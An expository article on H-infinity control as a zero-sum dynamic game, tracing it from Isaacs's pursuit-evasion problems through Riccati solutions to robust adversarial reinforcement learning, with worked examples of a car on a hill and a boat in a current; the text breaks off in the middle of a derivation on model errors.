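# H-infinity control as a dynamic game and its descendants in robust adversarial reinforcement learning

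## Feedback control, worst-case gain and two-player games

H-infinity control is a method of designing feedback controllers that limit the effect of the worst disturbance a machine can meet. The disturbance may be a gust on an aircraft, a slope under a car or an error in a sensor. Engineers can treat the design as a dynamic game, a contest that unfolds over time, in which the controller faces an imagined opponent who chooses the most harmful disturbance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs improve their behaviour by trial and error, later adopted this approach and replaced the imagined opponent with a trained one.

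Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, treat the underlying problem as central to control theory: finding a controller that performs acceptably for a whole family of plants (the systems under control, as the designer models them) and under many kinds of input. When the designer can solve the game, the solution comes with a proof that no disturbance of a specified kind has more than a specified effect. Training against an opponent does not by itself provide such a proof.

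### A car on a hilly road

Cruise control is one of the simplest feedback systems in everyday use. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) models a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear with a set speed of 20 m/s. On a flat road, the car needs a throttle setting of about 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1, to hold that speed.

The state of a plant is the list of numbers that, together with all later inputs, fixes its future. For this car one number is enough, the speed. Let x be the speed minus 20, and let the control input u be the throttle setting minus 0.17. The disturbance w is any input that the controller does not choose. The main one here is the slope, which we can express as the acceleration that gravity adds or takes away, so that a climb of 4 degrees gives w ≈ −0.684 m/s². For small deviations Murray and Åström's model then reduces to

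dx/dt = −0.0101 x + 1.32 u + w.

The system also has two outputs. The measured output y is what the controller can read, here the speedometer (whose errors would also be part of w). The performance output z contains whatever the designer wants to keep small. In *Lecture 25*, a set of MIT course slides, Frazzoli (2011) calls z a "virtual" output because it exists only for the design. For the car, z would combine the speed error and throttle use, with squared size q x² + r u², where q and r are weights the designer picks.

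A controller is a rule that turns the readings y into the input u. The rule u = −0.5x opens the throttle when the car is slow and closes it when the car is fast. Murray and Åström also simulate a rule that adds a response to the accumulated error. On the 4-degree hill, this second rule keeps the speed error under 1 m/s and returns the car to the set speed after 20 seconds. On a 6-degree hill, the throttle reaches its maximum, and the linear equation above no longer describes the car because it permits any value of u. Every guarantee in the subject has a similar limit, since a theorem about the plant applies to the real machine only where the model describes it.

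### Average case and worst case

The energy of a signal is the integral of its squared size over time. Ten seconds of the 4-degree climb have an energy of 0.684² × 10, or about 4.7. The square root of the energy, written ‖w‖, measures the size of the whole signal. The definitions that follow exclude disturbances with infinite energy, such as a climb that never ends.

For a plant that starts from rest, the gain from disturbance to output is the ratio ‖z‖/‖w‖, and the H-infinity norm is the largest value this ratio can approach over all disturbances of finite energy. For a stable linear plant with constant coefficients, this norm equals the peak of the frequency response, which is how the *Control System Toolbox Function Reference* (2005) defines it. The peak is the most that the system amplifies a steady oscillation of any frequency.

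If we count only the speed error in z, the car's worst-case gain with no control is 1/0.0101, or about 99. Under the rule u = −0.5x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −0.670x + w, and the gain at frequency ω (in radians per second) is 1/√(ω² + 0.670²). The gain is 0.31 for hills that repeat every two seconds and 1.09 for hills that repeat every ten seconds. As the hills get longer, it approaches 1.49, which is the H-infinity norm. A steeper rule, u = −5x, would reduce the norm to 0.15, but an error of 1 m/s would then require a throttle change of 5 on a scale that ends at 1. The weight r on the throttle is meant to prevent such designs.

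The H2 norm is an older criterion based on the same frequency response. It measures the output when the input is white noise, a random signal with equal power at all frequencies. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) describes the corresponding cost as amplification averaged over all input frequencies. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design, which belongs to this family, models disturbances as Gaussian and minimises the expected cost. According to Başar and Bernhard, it was one of two approaches that dominated the 1960s and early 1970s.

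The two criteria can give very different results for the same plant. Suppose a plant has a narrow resonance, a small band of frequencies to which it responds strongly. The resonance adds little to the average response but determines the maximum. An H2 design may leave it in place if the noise model is right, while an H-infinity design must reduce it, which usually means a larger response at other frequencies. Frazzoli notes that a controller with the lowest possible H-infinity norm makes the peak gain the same at every frequency, so the response does not fade at high frequencies, where engineers normally want it to. He adds that such a controller is not unique and is hard to compute.

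In practice, designers therefore make the problem easier by fixing a number γ, the attenuation level, and looking for a controller that stabilises the plant and keeps the gain at or below γ. If one exists, they try a smaller γ, and if none exists, a larger one. Frazzoli's version of this search starts with the interval between zero and the H-infinity norm of the H2 design and halves it at each step. The search converges to γ*, the optimal attenuation level, and no admissible controller can achieve a gain below it.

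### A gain bound as the sign of a payoff

The condition ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ looks like a statement about ratios. Squaring it and moving everything to one side turns it into a statement about a sum. A controller achieves gain at most γ exactly when, for a plant that starts from rest,

J = ∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt ≤ 0 for every disturbance w of finite energy.

The energy of the output never exceeds γ² times the energy of the disturbance. This step does not require the plant to be linear.

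*Ternary Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Robust Control* (2020) states the condition with a strict inequality for all disturbances, but the strict inequality can hold only for nonzero ones. When w = 0, a plant that starts at rest stays at rest, so J is exactly zero.

The condition also requires the system to start "from rest". If the car starts 2 m/s too slow, z has positive energy even on a flat road, so no finite γ satisfies the condition. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, treats an unknown starting state as one more disturbance and subtracts a further term, γ² times a weighted square of that state.

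The expression J can be read as the payoff to a player who chooses the disturbance. This player gains the output energy and loses γ² times the disturbance energy. If γ is large enough, the player can do no better than choose zero disturbance, which gives a payoff of zero. If γ is too small, some disturbance makes J positive. When the plant and controller are both linear, J then has no upper bound, because doubling the disturbance doubles the output and multiplies J by four. The best payoff against a given linear controller is therefore either zero or infinite, and the value of γ at which it switches is the H-infinity norm.

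### Zero-sum games and their values

A zero-sum game has two players and one payoff, which one player tries to minimize and the other to maximize. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to everything a player might know when they act.

The order of commitment can matter. In a toy version of the car, the controller chooses "more throttle" or "less throttle", the disturbance player chooses "uphill" or "downhill", and the controller pays 1 if the two do not fit and 0 if they do. A controller that has to announce its choice first always pays 1. If the disturbance player has to announce first, the controller always pays 0. These two numbers are the upper and lower values of the game:

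upper value = inf over controllers of sup over disturbances of J
lower value = sup over disturbances of inf over controllers of J

Inf and sup are the smallest and largest levels that the players can reach or approach. The lower value never exceeds the upper. When the two are equal, that number is the value of the game. A saddle point is a pair of strategies (u*, w*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone, so that J(u*, w) ≤ J(u*, w*) ≤ J(u, w*) for all alternatives u and w. The toy game has no saddle point in fixed choices, but it has one, with value 1/2, if both players may toss a coin.

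Xiao and Başar point out in their work on nonlinear plants that the upper value is the relevant one for H-infinity control. The engineer chooses a control law before the car meets any hill, and the guarantee has to cover the worst hills for that law. In Bernhard's formulation, some controller can hold the gain to γ if and only if the upper value of the game with payoff J is at most zero.

Xiao and Başar nevertheless calculate with the lower value, which is technically easier. They can do so under Isaacs' condition, which requires that the order of minimising over u and maximising over w make no difference at each instant. The condition holds whenever the two inputs act on the plant separately and the payoff contains no term that mixes them. The cruise-control model satisfies it, but the toy game without coins does not.

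### Who knows what when they move

An open-loop strategy fixes the player's whole signal in advance as a function of time, while a feedback strategy lets each action depend on the current state. If a single decision-maker controls a plant with no uncertainty, both lead to the same result because the state never departs from the plan, but the results can differ when there is an opponent.

In the car example, a throttle schedule cannot respond to an unplanned hill, so the speed error from the hill decays no faster than it would in a car with no control. No schedule can guarantee a gain below about 99, while the simple feedback rule guarantees 1.49. Bernhard proves a related general result for linear plants with quadratic payoffs. A saddle point in open-loop strategies exists only if a certain matrix equation, which contains no term for the controller's input, has a solution. Whenever it does,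 the matching equation for feedback strategies also has a solution, so the conditions on the plant are weaker for feedback.

Knowing the opponent's current move helps even more. A controller that could measure the slope at each instant would set u = −w/1.32 and cancel the hill completely. The usual assumption rules this out. In *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015), "complete information" means that both players know the state exactly and without delay, but usually not each other's control.

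The disturbance player, on the other hand, loses nothing by fixing its whole schedule in advance. Bernhard cites a lemma of Berkovitz that, against a fixed feedback controller, the disturbance player's best feedback strategy achieves no more than its best schedule. With the controller fixed and no chance involved, the player can work out the whole run beforehand. This is why a gain defined over signals w(t) can yield the same number as a game played with strategies. If the plant also contains random noise, the argument fails, and an opponent who watches the state may do better than one who does not.

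Information has stranger effects outside zero-sum games. *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, a lecture by Başar (2026), returns to an example he published in 1974. The state is a single number, one player moves twice and the other once, and each has their own quadratic cost. If the first player may remember the starting state when making the second move, the game has uncountably many Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), with different costs. Adding a little independent random noise to the state at every step leaves only one of them. In a zero-sum game, all saddle points have the same value. Even so, Başar and Bernhard blame the limited success of the first game-theoretic controllers, in the 1960s, on a theory that did not yet handle information properly.

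### Markov decision processes and Markov games

Reinforcement learning addresses similar problems in discrete time, with random state transitions. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a feedback strategy that assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The return is the sum of rewards along a run, usually with the reward at step t multiplied by βᵗ, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. In policy gradient methods, the policy is a function with adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network. These methods run the policy, use the rewards to estimate how the expected return would change with each parameter, and move the parameters a small step in the direction that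 increases the expected return.

In a Markov game, the next state and the rewards depend on the actions of several players. Each player generally has a separate reward function, but in the two-player zero-sum case the second player's reward is the negative of the first player's (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the second player has only one action available, the game is an ordinary Markov decision process (*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, 2013). In robust reinforcement learning, the first player is the agent, the learned controller, and the second is the adversary, a trained opponent that perturbs the agent.

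The value of such a game ties the steps together. Suppose that V(s′) is already known for every possible next state s′. Then each pair of actions a and o in state s is worth

R(s, a, o) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a, o) V(s′),

where R is the agent's reward, P the probability of reaching s′, and the sum runs over all s′. These numbers form a table with a row for each action of the agent and a column for each action of the opponent. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) treats the table as a small one-shot game, and V(s) is the value of that game. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that discounted zero-sum games of this kind have an equilibrium, a result on which *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) builds. The equilibrium may require random actions, for the same reason as in the toy game with the throttle.

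*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to the H-infinity problem, distinguishes games in which the players take turns from games in which they act simultaneously, and mainly studies the second kind. It also notes that a saddle-point policy and an H-infinity controller coincide only under special conditions, such as linearity.

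Reinforcement learning often uses γ for the discount factor, but below, γ always means the attenuation level and β the discount factor. Discounting also affects any gain bound. If a learner uses discounted sums, a payoff at or below zero bounds the ratio of discounted energies. With β = 0.99, output energy that arrives 500 steps after the start counts for less than one per cent of its actual size, so a slow, growing response can satisfy the discounted bound and still violate the undiscounted bound that H-infinity control was meant to give.

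## From pursuit and evasion to a game against disturbances

The opponent in the first differential games was an evader trying to escape a pursuer. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs began to develop the theory at the RAND Corporation, which he had joined in 1948. Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, dates Isaacs's first RAND paper on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, to November 1951. Isaacs summarised his results in four memoranda around the turn of 1955 and left RAND that winter. The work remained largely unknown outside RAND until he revised the memoranda as the opening chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965).

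### Isaacs's pursuit problems and his equation

The best-known problem in the book is the homicidal chauffeur, in which the driver of a fast car with a minimum turning radius tries to run over a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) describes it as a stand-in for military problems that were harder to publish. In a variant, the two-cars problem, both players have a minimum turning radius, as in a dogfight between aircraft.

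Isaacs split such problems into two parts. The "game of kind" is about whether the pursuer can force a capture. Its solution divides the starting positions into capturable and safe ones, separated by a surface he called a barrier. The "game of degree" is about how long the capture takes when both sides play well.

To solve a game of degree, Isaacs used what he called the tenet of transition, now better known as Bellman's principle of optimality. Suppose the state follows dx/dt = f(x, u, v), where the pursuer chooses u to minimise the payoff and the evader chooses v to maximise it. The payoff is a final cost K(x(T)) plus the integral of a running cost L(x, u, v). Let V(t, x) be the value of the game that remains at time t from state x. Over a short interval, V must equal the running cost plus the value at the next state, with both players acting as well as they can. As the interval shrinks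 to zero, this becomes the Isaacs equation,

∂V/∂t + min over u of max over v of [L(x, u, v) + ∇V · f(x, u, v)] = 0, with V(T, x) = K(x).

Isaacs' condition requires that the order of min and max make no difference to the value of this bracket, at every time, in every state and for every vector in place of ∇V. The bracket (u + v)², with u and v between −1 and 1, violates the condition in the same way as the toy throttle game, because its value is 1 if the minimiser commits first and 0 if the maximiser does. Pursuit games avoid the problem because each player's control moves only that player and the payoff is the time until capture. The condition can also hold when the payoff mixes the controls. Bernhard notes that it still holds with a product of u and v in a linear-quadratic game, where the payoff curves upwards in u and downwards in v.

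The equation is much harder to solve than to write down. Bernhard puts the practical limit at three or four state variables, because the solution may have creases that can be located only by constructing it over the whole state space. The one exception he gives is the linear-quadratic game, which has linear equations of motion and quadratic costs.

### The interception game

*Differential games and optimal pursuit-evasion strategies* (Ho, Bryson and Baron, 1965) solved a pursuit problem of this exceptional kind. The pursuer and evader have linear equations of motion, know the full state at every moment and play until a fixed time T. The payoff is the weighted squared distance between them at time T, plus the pursuer's energy term and minus the evader's. The pursuer's energy is divided by c_p and the evader's by c_e, which represent the energy each player has available.

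The players' positions and velocities matter only through the predicted miss, the distance by which the pursuer would miss at time T if both players stopped steering now. Ho and colleagues first calculated the best controls as schedules fixed at the start. But any moment can be treated as the start, and both players always know the state, so each can recompute the schedule continuously. The result is a feedback strategy in which each player's acceleration is proportional to the predicted miss.

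For a missile and a target close to a collision course, let y be the missile's sideways offset from the target, ẏ its rate of change and τ the time left. The predicted miss is y + ẏτ. If the weight on the final distance grows without limit, so that the pursuer has to hit, the missile's best sideways acceleration is

a = −3 (y + ẏτ) / [(1 − c_e/c_p) τ²].

At closing speed V, the distance between the two is Vτ, and the line of sight makes a small angle y/(Vτ) with the collision course. That angle changes at the rate (y + ẏτ)/(Vτ²). The missile should therefore accelerate in proportion to the closing speed times the turning rate of the line of sight. Many guidance systems already used this rule, called proportional navigation.

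The formula also gives the constant of proportionality, 3/(1 − c_e/c_p). The constant is 3 against a target that cannot manoeuvre and 5 against one with two fifths of the missile's energy. Engineers had found by experience that values between 3 and 5 worked best. The formula gives the lower limit without a free parameter, but the match at the upper limit is weak evidence because a suitable choice of energy ratio gives any constant above 3.

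According to Weintraub and colleagues, a later NASA report used the game to compare a manually piloted vehicle with an optimally controlled one. The report concluded that such solutions could give pilots useful information but were not yet an accepted means of automatic control.

### A one-dimensional version

A single state variable is enough to show how the solution works. Let x be the predicted miss, with dx/dt = u + v and payoff

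J = s·x(T)² + ∫ (u² − γ²v²) dt, integrated from 0 to T.

Here s is the weight on the final miss, and γ² is the evader's penalty per unit of energy. This penalty plays the same role as c_p/c_e in the interception game.

Suppose that the value has the form V = P(t)x². The Isaacs equation then separates into

(dP/dt)x² + min over u of (u² + 2Pxu) + max over v of (2Pxv − γ²v²) = 0.

The minimum occurs at u = −Px and equals −P²x². The maximum occurs at v = Px/γ² and equals P²x²/γ². What remains is the game Riccati equation for this problem, dP/dt = (1 − 1/γ²)P², with P(T) = s. Dividing by P² shows that 1/P changes at a constant rate, so

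1/P(t) = 1/s + (1 − 1/γ²)(T − t).

We can check the result without the Isaacs equation. If we differentiate Px² along any run of the game, complete the squares and integrate, we get

J = P(0)x(0)² + ∫ (u + Px)² dt − γ² ∫ (v − Px/γ²)² dt.

If the pursuer plays u = −Px, the first integral is zero and the second can only reduce J. The payoff is therefore at most P(0)x(0)² whatever the evader does. This makes P a certificate, something anyone can check to confirm the bound.

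### Conjugate points

The certificate exists only if P stays finite over the whole game. When γ² is at least 1, so that the evader's energy costs at least as much as the pursuer's, 1/P never falls below 1/s and the game can be as long as we like. A cheaper evader changes this. With s = 1 and γ² = 0.5,

1/P(t) = 1 − (T − t).

Working backwards from the end, P starts at 1, reaches 2 when 0.5 time units remain and 10 when 0.9 remain, and becomes infinite when one unit remains. This time is called a conjugate point, a term from the calculus of variations.

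A direct calculation shows what the evader can do there. Suppose the game starts with τ time units left and a predicted miss of x₀. The evader applies a constant control v = c and even announces it in advance. The pursuer's best reply is also constant, and it leads to

J = (x₀ + cτ)²/(1 + τ) − c²τ/2.

The terms in c² sum to c²τ(τ − 1)/(2(1 + τ)). With less than one time unit left, this sum is negative, so a very large c lowers the evader's payoff J. With more than one unit left, it is positive, and the evader can make J arbitrarily large by increasing c. For example, with two units left and x₀ = 0, the payoff is c²/3. At exactly one unit, J = x₀²/2 + x₀c, which is still unbounded unless the predicted miss is zero.

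For a real aircraft, an infinite payoff is an artefact of the model, which penalises the evader's energy use but does not limit how hard it can turn. The finding that carries over compares the two players' influence over the final miss. Ho and colleagues proved that the pursuer can force a capture when its influence is greater than the evader's in every direction that matters. In one dimension, this condition reduces to γ² > 1.

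A finite P over the whole game is sufficient for a saddle point in feedback strategies. Whether it is also necessary remained open until 1979, when Bernhard's *Linear-Quadratic, Two-Person, Zero-Sum Differential Games* showed that it is not. Suppose the weight on the evader's energy is γ² = 2 until one time unit before the end, then switches to 0.5. Going backwards from the end, 1/P falls from 1 to 0 at the switch and then rises again, reaching 0.5 when two units remain. A pursuer who starts that early can steer the predicted miss to zero at the switch. The feedback gain P grows without limit as the switch approaches, but the miss shrinks fast enough to keep the control −Px finite when both players play optimally.

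Bernhard calls a conjugate point of this kind "even". It cannot occur in the one-dimensional game with constant weights on the controls, because 1/P is then a straight line that crosses zero and stays negative. He also proved that when his exact conditions fail, the evader can make the payoff arbitrarily large. If they fail later in the game, the evader can do nothing until that point and then act.

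### From an evader to a disturbance

The same algebra applies when v is the wind instead of an evader's control. If the plant starts from rest, the bound becomes J ≤ 0, which is the condition for a worst-case gain of at most γ from v to an output made up of the control effort and the weighted final miss. If a conjugate point occurs during the game, the design cannot achieve that gain. With s = 1, a game of length T has no conjugate point as long as γ² > T/(1 + T), so the optimal attenuation level γ* is √(T/(1 + T)). It is about 0.71 for T = 1 and approaches 1 as T grows.

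Replacing the evader with a disturbance changes the meaning of γ². In the interception game, γ² reflects the energy supplies of the two vehicles, whereas a control designer tries to make it as small as possible. The designer also cares only about the upper value of the game, and so needs only the half of the saddle-point condition that guarantees the controller's performance against any disturbance. An evader would need the other half, which guarantees its result against any pursuer.

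Soon after Isaacs's book, engineers tried designing controllers against an imagined opponent who chose either the disturbances or the errors in the plant's parameters. Başar and Bernhard trace the name "minimax controller" to the statistical decision theory of the 1950s. The theory still dealt poorly with imperfect information. In 1968 Behn and Ho solved a class of interception games in which one player has only noisy measurements, but the other still knows the state perfectly. In 1976 Mageirou gave a condition under which games of infinite length have a value, although the obvious strategy for the maximising player may not belong to a saddle point.

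H-infinity control began outside game theory. In 1981 George Zames formulated feedback design in the frequency domain as minimising a weighted H-infinity norm. Papers by Petersen (1987) and by Zhou and Khargonekar (1988) brought Riccati equations into the subject. In 1989 Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis used two Riccati equations to solve the problem for plants with constant coefficients and incomplete measurements.

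The quadratic terms in these equations can have either sign, unlike those in the Riccati equations of ordinary optimal control, because each is the difference between two contributions, one of them divided by γ². In the one-dimensional game, this difference is the factor 1 − 1/γ², where the pursuer contributes 1 and the evader contributes 1/γ².

Limebeer, Anderson, Khargonekar and Green used the connection explicitly in *Game theoretic approach to H control for time-varying systems* (1992). They derived a formula for all controllers that meet a given bound, and proved the conditions sufficient with little more than completing the square, as in the one-dimensional case above. Başar and Bernhard had published a book based on the game approach in 1991, with a second edition in 1995.

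### What the game view added

For a linear plant with constant coefficients and an infinite horizon, the game gives the same optimal attenuation level as frequency-domain methods. The game is more useful when a frequency response is unavailable or does not describe what the designer needs to know. For instance, a missile engagement lasts a few seconds, but a frequency response describes behaviour over unlimited time. In the one-dimensional game, a designer who used the infinite-horizon level of 1 for an engagement of one time unit would overestimate the worst case by about 40 per cent.

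Plants whose coefficients change over time, such as a rocket that burns fuel, have no single frequency response. Completing the square still works for them, because P already varies with time and its equation can include the changing coefficients. Tadmor obtained results for such plants in 1990, and Limebeer and colleagues extended them. When measurements are incomplete, their method requires two Riccati differential equations to have solutions over the whole interval.

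The game can also be used to calculate how much better a controller does with more information. Around 1990, Başar derived attenuation levels for controllers that receive the state after a delay or only at sampling times. In the one-dimensional game with s = 1 and a length of two time units, a controller that sees the state continuously can approach a gain of 0.82. With a single reading halfway through, the best gain is 1, and with no readings after the start it is 1.41. Frequency-domain methods do not readily give such figures, because a controller that reads the state once and then acts on a schedule does not have constant coefficients.

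The game also extends to nonlinear plants. The Isaacs equation then replaces the Riccati equation, and solving it is again practical only for up to three or four state variables.

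## The H-infinity game solved for a one-variable plant

In the interception game, the Riccati solution P changed with the time left to play. If the plant has constant coefficients and the game never ends, the time left is always the same, so P is constant and its differential equation becomes algebraic. For a plant with one state variable, the solution can be written in one line.

### The state-feedback result

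Wu, Zhu and Su (2026), in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, state the general problem for a controller that reads the full state. In slightly different letters, the plant is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where x, u and w are now lists of numbers and A, B and D are constant matrices. The payoff is

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²wᵀw) dt, integrated from 0 to ∞.

The designer chooses the weights Q and R, and the first two terms together are the squared size of the performance output z. The game Riccati equation is

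AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + γ⁻²PDDᵀP = 0,

and its solution gives both feedback strategies,

u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx and w = γ⁻²DᵀPx.

The value of the game from a starting state x₀ is x₀ᵀPx₀. Wu and colleagues assume that the control can stabilise the plant and that the weight Q penalises every unstable motion.

Without its last term, this is the equation for the linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator, the standard controller for a plant without an opponent. Under the same assumptions, the regulator's equation always has a suitable solution. The last term comes from the disturbance player, and because it has the opposite sign, the full equation may have no suitable solution.

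The equation is quadratic, so it can also have more than one solution. In a game of fixed length, the final condition determines which one to use, but an endless game has no final condition. Başar and Bernhard (2008) note in *Conjugate Points and Existence of Value* that stability matters here. The right P is the one that makes the plant stable when both players use their feedback strategies. Stan's course handout *H∞ optimal control* (2009) notes that at most one solution does this. With that solution, the plant is also stable without a disturbance exactly when P is positive definite.

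Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis proved in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (1989) that some stabilising controller keeps the gain strictly below γ if and only if the equation has such a solution with P ≥ 0.

### A boat in a current

The simplest plant with a disturbance is

dx/dt = u + w, with output z = (x, u).

Engineers call this plant an integrator because its state accumulates the inputs. An example is a boat whose pilot tries to keep it over a mark in a river. The boat's distance downstream of the mark is x, its speed through the water is u, and the speed of the current is w. The designer wants to keep the distance and the engine effort small, and weights them equally.

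As in the interception game, completing the square solves the problem. Take a constant P, add the rate of change of Px², which is 2Px(u + w), to the running payoff, and collect terms:

x² + u² − γ²w² + d(Px²)/dt = (u + Px)² − γ²(w − Px/γ²)² + [1 − (1 − 1/γ²)P²]x².

The last bracket vanishes if

P = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²).

The negative root also makes it vanish, but the feedback u = −Px would then drive the boat away from the mark. With the positive root, integrating up to any time T gives

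∫ (x² + u² − γ²w²) dt = Px(0)² − Px(T)² + ∫ (u + Px)² dt − γ² ∫ (w − Px/γ²)² dt.

The controller's best choice is u = −Px, and the worst disturbance is w = Px/γ².

Under u = −Px, the boat obeys dx/dt = −Px + w, and the gain at frequency ω is √(1 + P²)/√(ω² + P²). This peaks at ω = 0, so the controller achieves an overall gain of √(1 + 1/P²), or √(2 − 1/γ²). The table gives the results for four attenuation levels. Its last column is the energy the disturbance player spends if the boat starts at x = 1 and both players use their feedback strategies.

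| Level γ | Feedback gain P | Worst disturbance, w/x | Gain achieved | Disturbance energy from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1.414 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 0.289 | 1.323 | 0.048 |
| 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.98 | 1.083 | 4.72 |
| 1.01 | 7.12 | 6.98 | 1.010 | 174 |

Every design with a finite γ achieves a lower gain than the γ it specifies. For example, a design for a gain of 2 achieves 1.323. The difference between γ² and the square of the achieved gain is (γ − 1/γ)², which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

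The feedback w = Px/γ² is the "worst disturbance" in the sense that it maximises the payoff J, but it produces no current if the boat starts on its mark, since x = 0 gives w = 0. The currents that come closest to producing the achieved gain are long and nearly steady.

### Why no controller gets below 1

Suppose the current runs at speed 1 for a long time T and then stops, so that its energy is T. To stay near its mark, the boat has to travel almost the distance T upstream through the water, at an average speed close to 1. A constant speed uses the least energy for a given average speed, so the control energy is close to T or larger. Letting the boat drift saves little, because the output also includes the distance x. If the gain is finite, the drift by time T grows no faster than √T, so it is small compared with the distance to be covered, which grows like T.

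The ratio of the two energies therefore cannot stay below 1 as T grows. The argument uses no property of the controller, so it also holds for nonlinear controllers and even for one with a perfect forecast of the current. Since the feedback gains in the table bring the ratio as close to 1 as we like, the optimal attenuation level is γ* = 1.

A boat that could measure the current could set u = −w and stay exactly on its mark, with a gain of 1. No constant feedback gain achieves exactly 1, but measuring the current does not lower γ*. Doyle and colleagues proved more generally that when a controller measures the full state, also measuring the disturbance leaves the optimal level unchanged. The car that cancelled a hill completely had a gain of zero only because its output included the speed error but not the throttle.

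### γ as the price of a disturbance

The game penalizes the disturbance player by γ² for each unit of energy, so a lower γ means a stronger opponent. At γ = ∞, the player's best choice is no disturbance, and the controller is the ordinary LQ regulator, here u = −x. Doyle and colleagues show that the H-infinity controller approaches the H2 controller as γ grows, even when measurements are incomplete. Unlike the H2 feedback, the H-infinity feedback at any finite γ depends on D, the matrix that describes where the disturbance enters the plant, because the controller has to resist most where the disturbance can act.

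At γ = 2 the opponent has little effect. Starting from x = 1, it uses 0.048 units of energy, and the feedback gain is only 15 per cent above the regulator's. At γ = 1.01 it uses 174 units. The feedback is then −7.12x and the current is 6.98x, so they almost cancel, and the boat returns to its mark at a rate of only 0.14 (1/P), compared with 1 for the regulator in still water.

As γ falls towards 1, the feedback gain grows without limit while the benefit shrinks. Going from γ = 1.1 to 1.01 nearly triples the feedback gain but lowers the achieved gain by only 7 per cent. High feedback gains also use more control effort in ordinary conditions and pass more sensor noise to the engine.

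Below γ*, the upper value is infinite. With γ = 0.9, each unit of steady current incurs a penalty of 0.81 but forces the boat to use about one unit of control energy. The player choosing the current therefore gains roughly 0.19 per unit, with no limit on the number of units. The Riccati differential equation for games of finite length gives the same result. If we solve it backwards from an end with no final cost, P becomes infinite after 3.2 time units for γ = 0.9 and after 11.0 for γ = 0.99, so any longer game has a conjugate point.

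Penalizing disturbance energy at a fixed weight can lead to a different optimal controller than limiting the total energy. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) studies a discrete-time game of finite length in which the total disturbance energy is bounded. The linear H-infinity controller is optimal for starting states in a region around zero. Outside that region the optimal controller is nonlinear, even though the plant is linear, and for large starting states it approaches the LQ regulator.

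The last column of the table suggests why. When the boat starts at x = 1, a budget of 4.72 units corresponds to γ = 1.1. If it starts at x = 10, every energy in the column grows by a factor of 100, and the same budget corresponds to a γ close to 2. The opponent is then weak relative to the state that the controller has to correct, so milder feedback is best. A linear H-infinity design uses one γ for all states. Its gain bound remains valid far from the mark, but its feedback is stronger there than a known budget would justify.

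### Searching for γ*

For most plants, no formula gives γ*, so the designer has to search for it. For the boat, Frazzoli's halving method starts with the interval from 0 to 1.414, where 1.414 is the gain of the LQ regulator.

The first midpoint is 0.707, where 1 − 1/γ² is negative and P has no real value, so 0.707 becomes the lower end. At the next midpoint, 1.061, the formula gives P = 3, so 1.061 becomes the upper end. The midpoints 0.884 and 0.972 both fail, and 1.016 succeeds with P = 5.58. After five steps, γ* lies between 0.972 and 1.016, and the designer has a working controller for γ = 1.016.

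With many state variables, a computer needs a reliable way to decide whether a suitable P exists. Doyle and colleagues use a matrix with twice as many rows as the plant has state variables:

H = [ A, γ⁻²DDᵀ − BR⁻¹Bᵀ ; −Q, −Aᵀ ].

If H has an eigenvalue on the imaginary axis, the level γ cannot be achieved. Otherwise half the eigenvalues are stable, and their eigenvectors determine P, provided that a certain block of the eigenvector matrix is invertible. P must also satisfy P ≥ 0. For the boat, the eigenvalues are ±√(1 − 1/γ²), which are real for γ > 1, zero at γ = 1 and imaginary for γ < 1.

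H2 design needs no such search, because one pass through the equations gives the optimum. Doyle and colleagues compare this difference to the one between two measures of a matrix's size. A finite calculation gives the sum of squared entries exactly, but finding the largest singular value requires iteration.

### The bound for every disturbance

Suppose the designer installs u = −Px and nobody plays the worst disturbance. The current is simply whatever the river does. The identity for the boat then becomes

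d(Px²)/dt = γ²w² − |z|² − γ²(w − Px/γ²)².

The last term is never positive, so

d(Px²)/dt ≤ γ²w² − |z|².

Control theorists call this a dissipation inequality. If we think of Px² as a store, the disturbance fills it at a rate of at most γ²w² and the output drains it at the rate |z|². The store can never be negative, so the total output is limited by what was there at the start and what the disturbance has added. Up to any time T,

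∫ |z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫ |w|² dt + Px(0)².

Stan derives the gain bound for general linear plants from the same inequality, with xᵀPx as the storage function. The bound holds whether the current is random, periodic or controlled by someone watching the boat. It also holds up to any finite time for a current that never stops, even though the total energy of such a current is infinite.

For example, if a current of speed 1 runs for ten time units against the γ = 2 design, with the boat initially on its mark, the guaranteed bound on output energy is 40. The actual output energy is 16.0, and the achieved gain of 1.323 would have given a bound of 17.5. The guaranteed bound is loose when the design level is well above γ*.

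### Errors in the model as disturbances

The same bound can protect against some errors in the model. Suppose that part of w does not come from the river but from dynamics that the designer left out, which respond to the boat's own position and engine. Write this as w = Δz + d, where Δ is an unknown stable system with gain δ and d is the remaining outside disturbance. If the controlled plant has gain at most γ, then

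‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ ≤ γδ‖z‖ + γ‖d‖.

If γδ is less than 1, we can rearrange this to get

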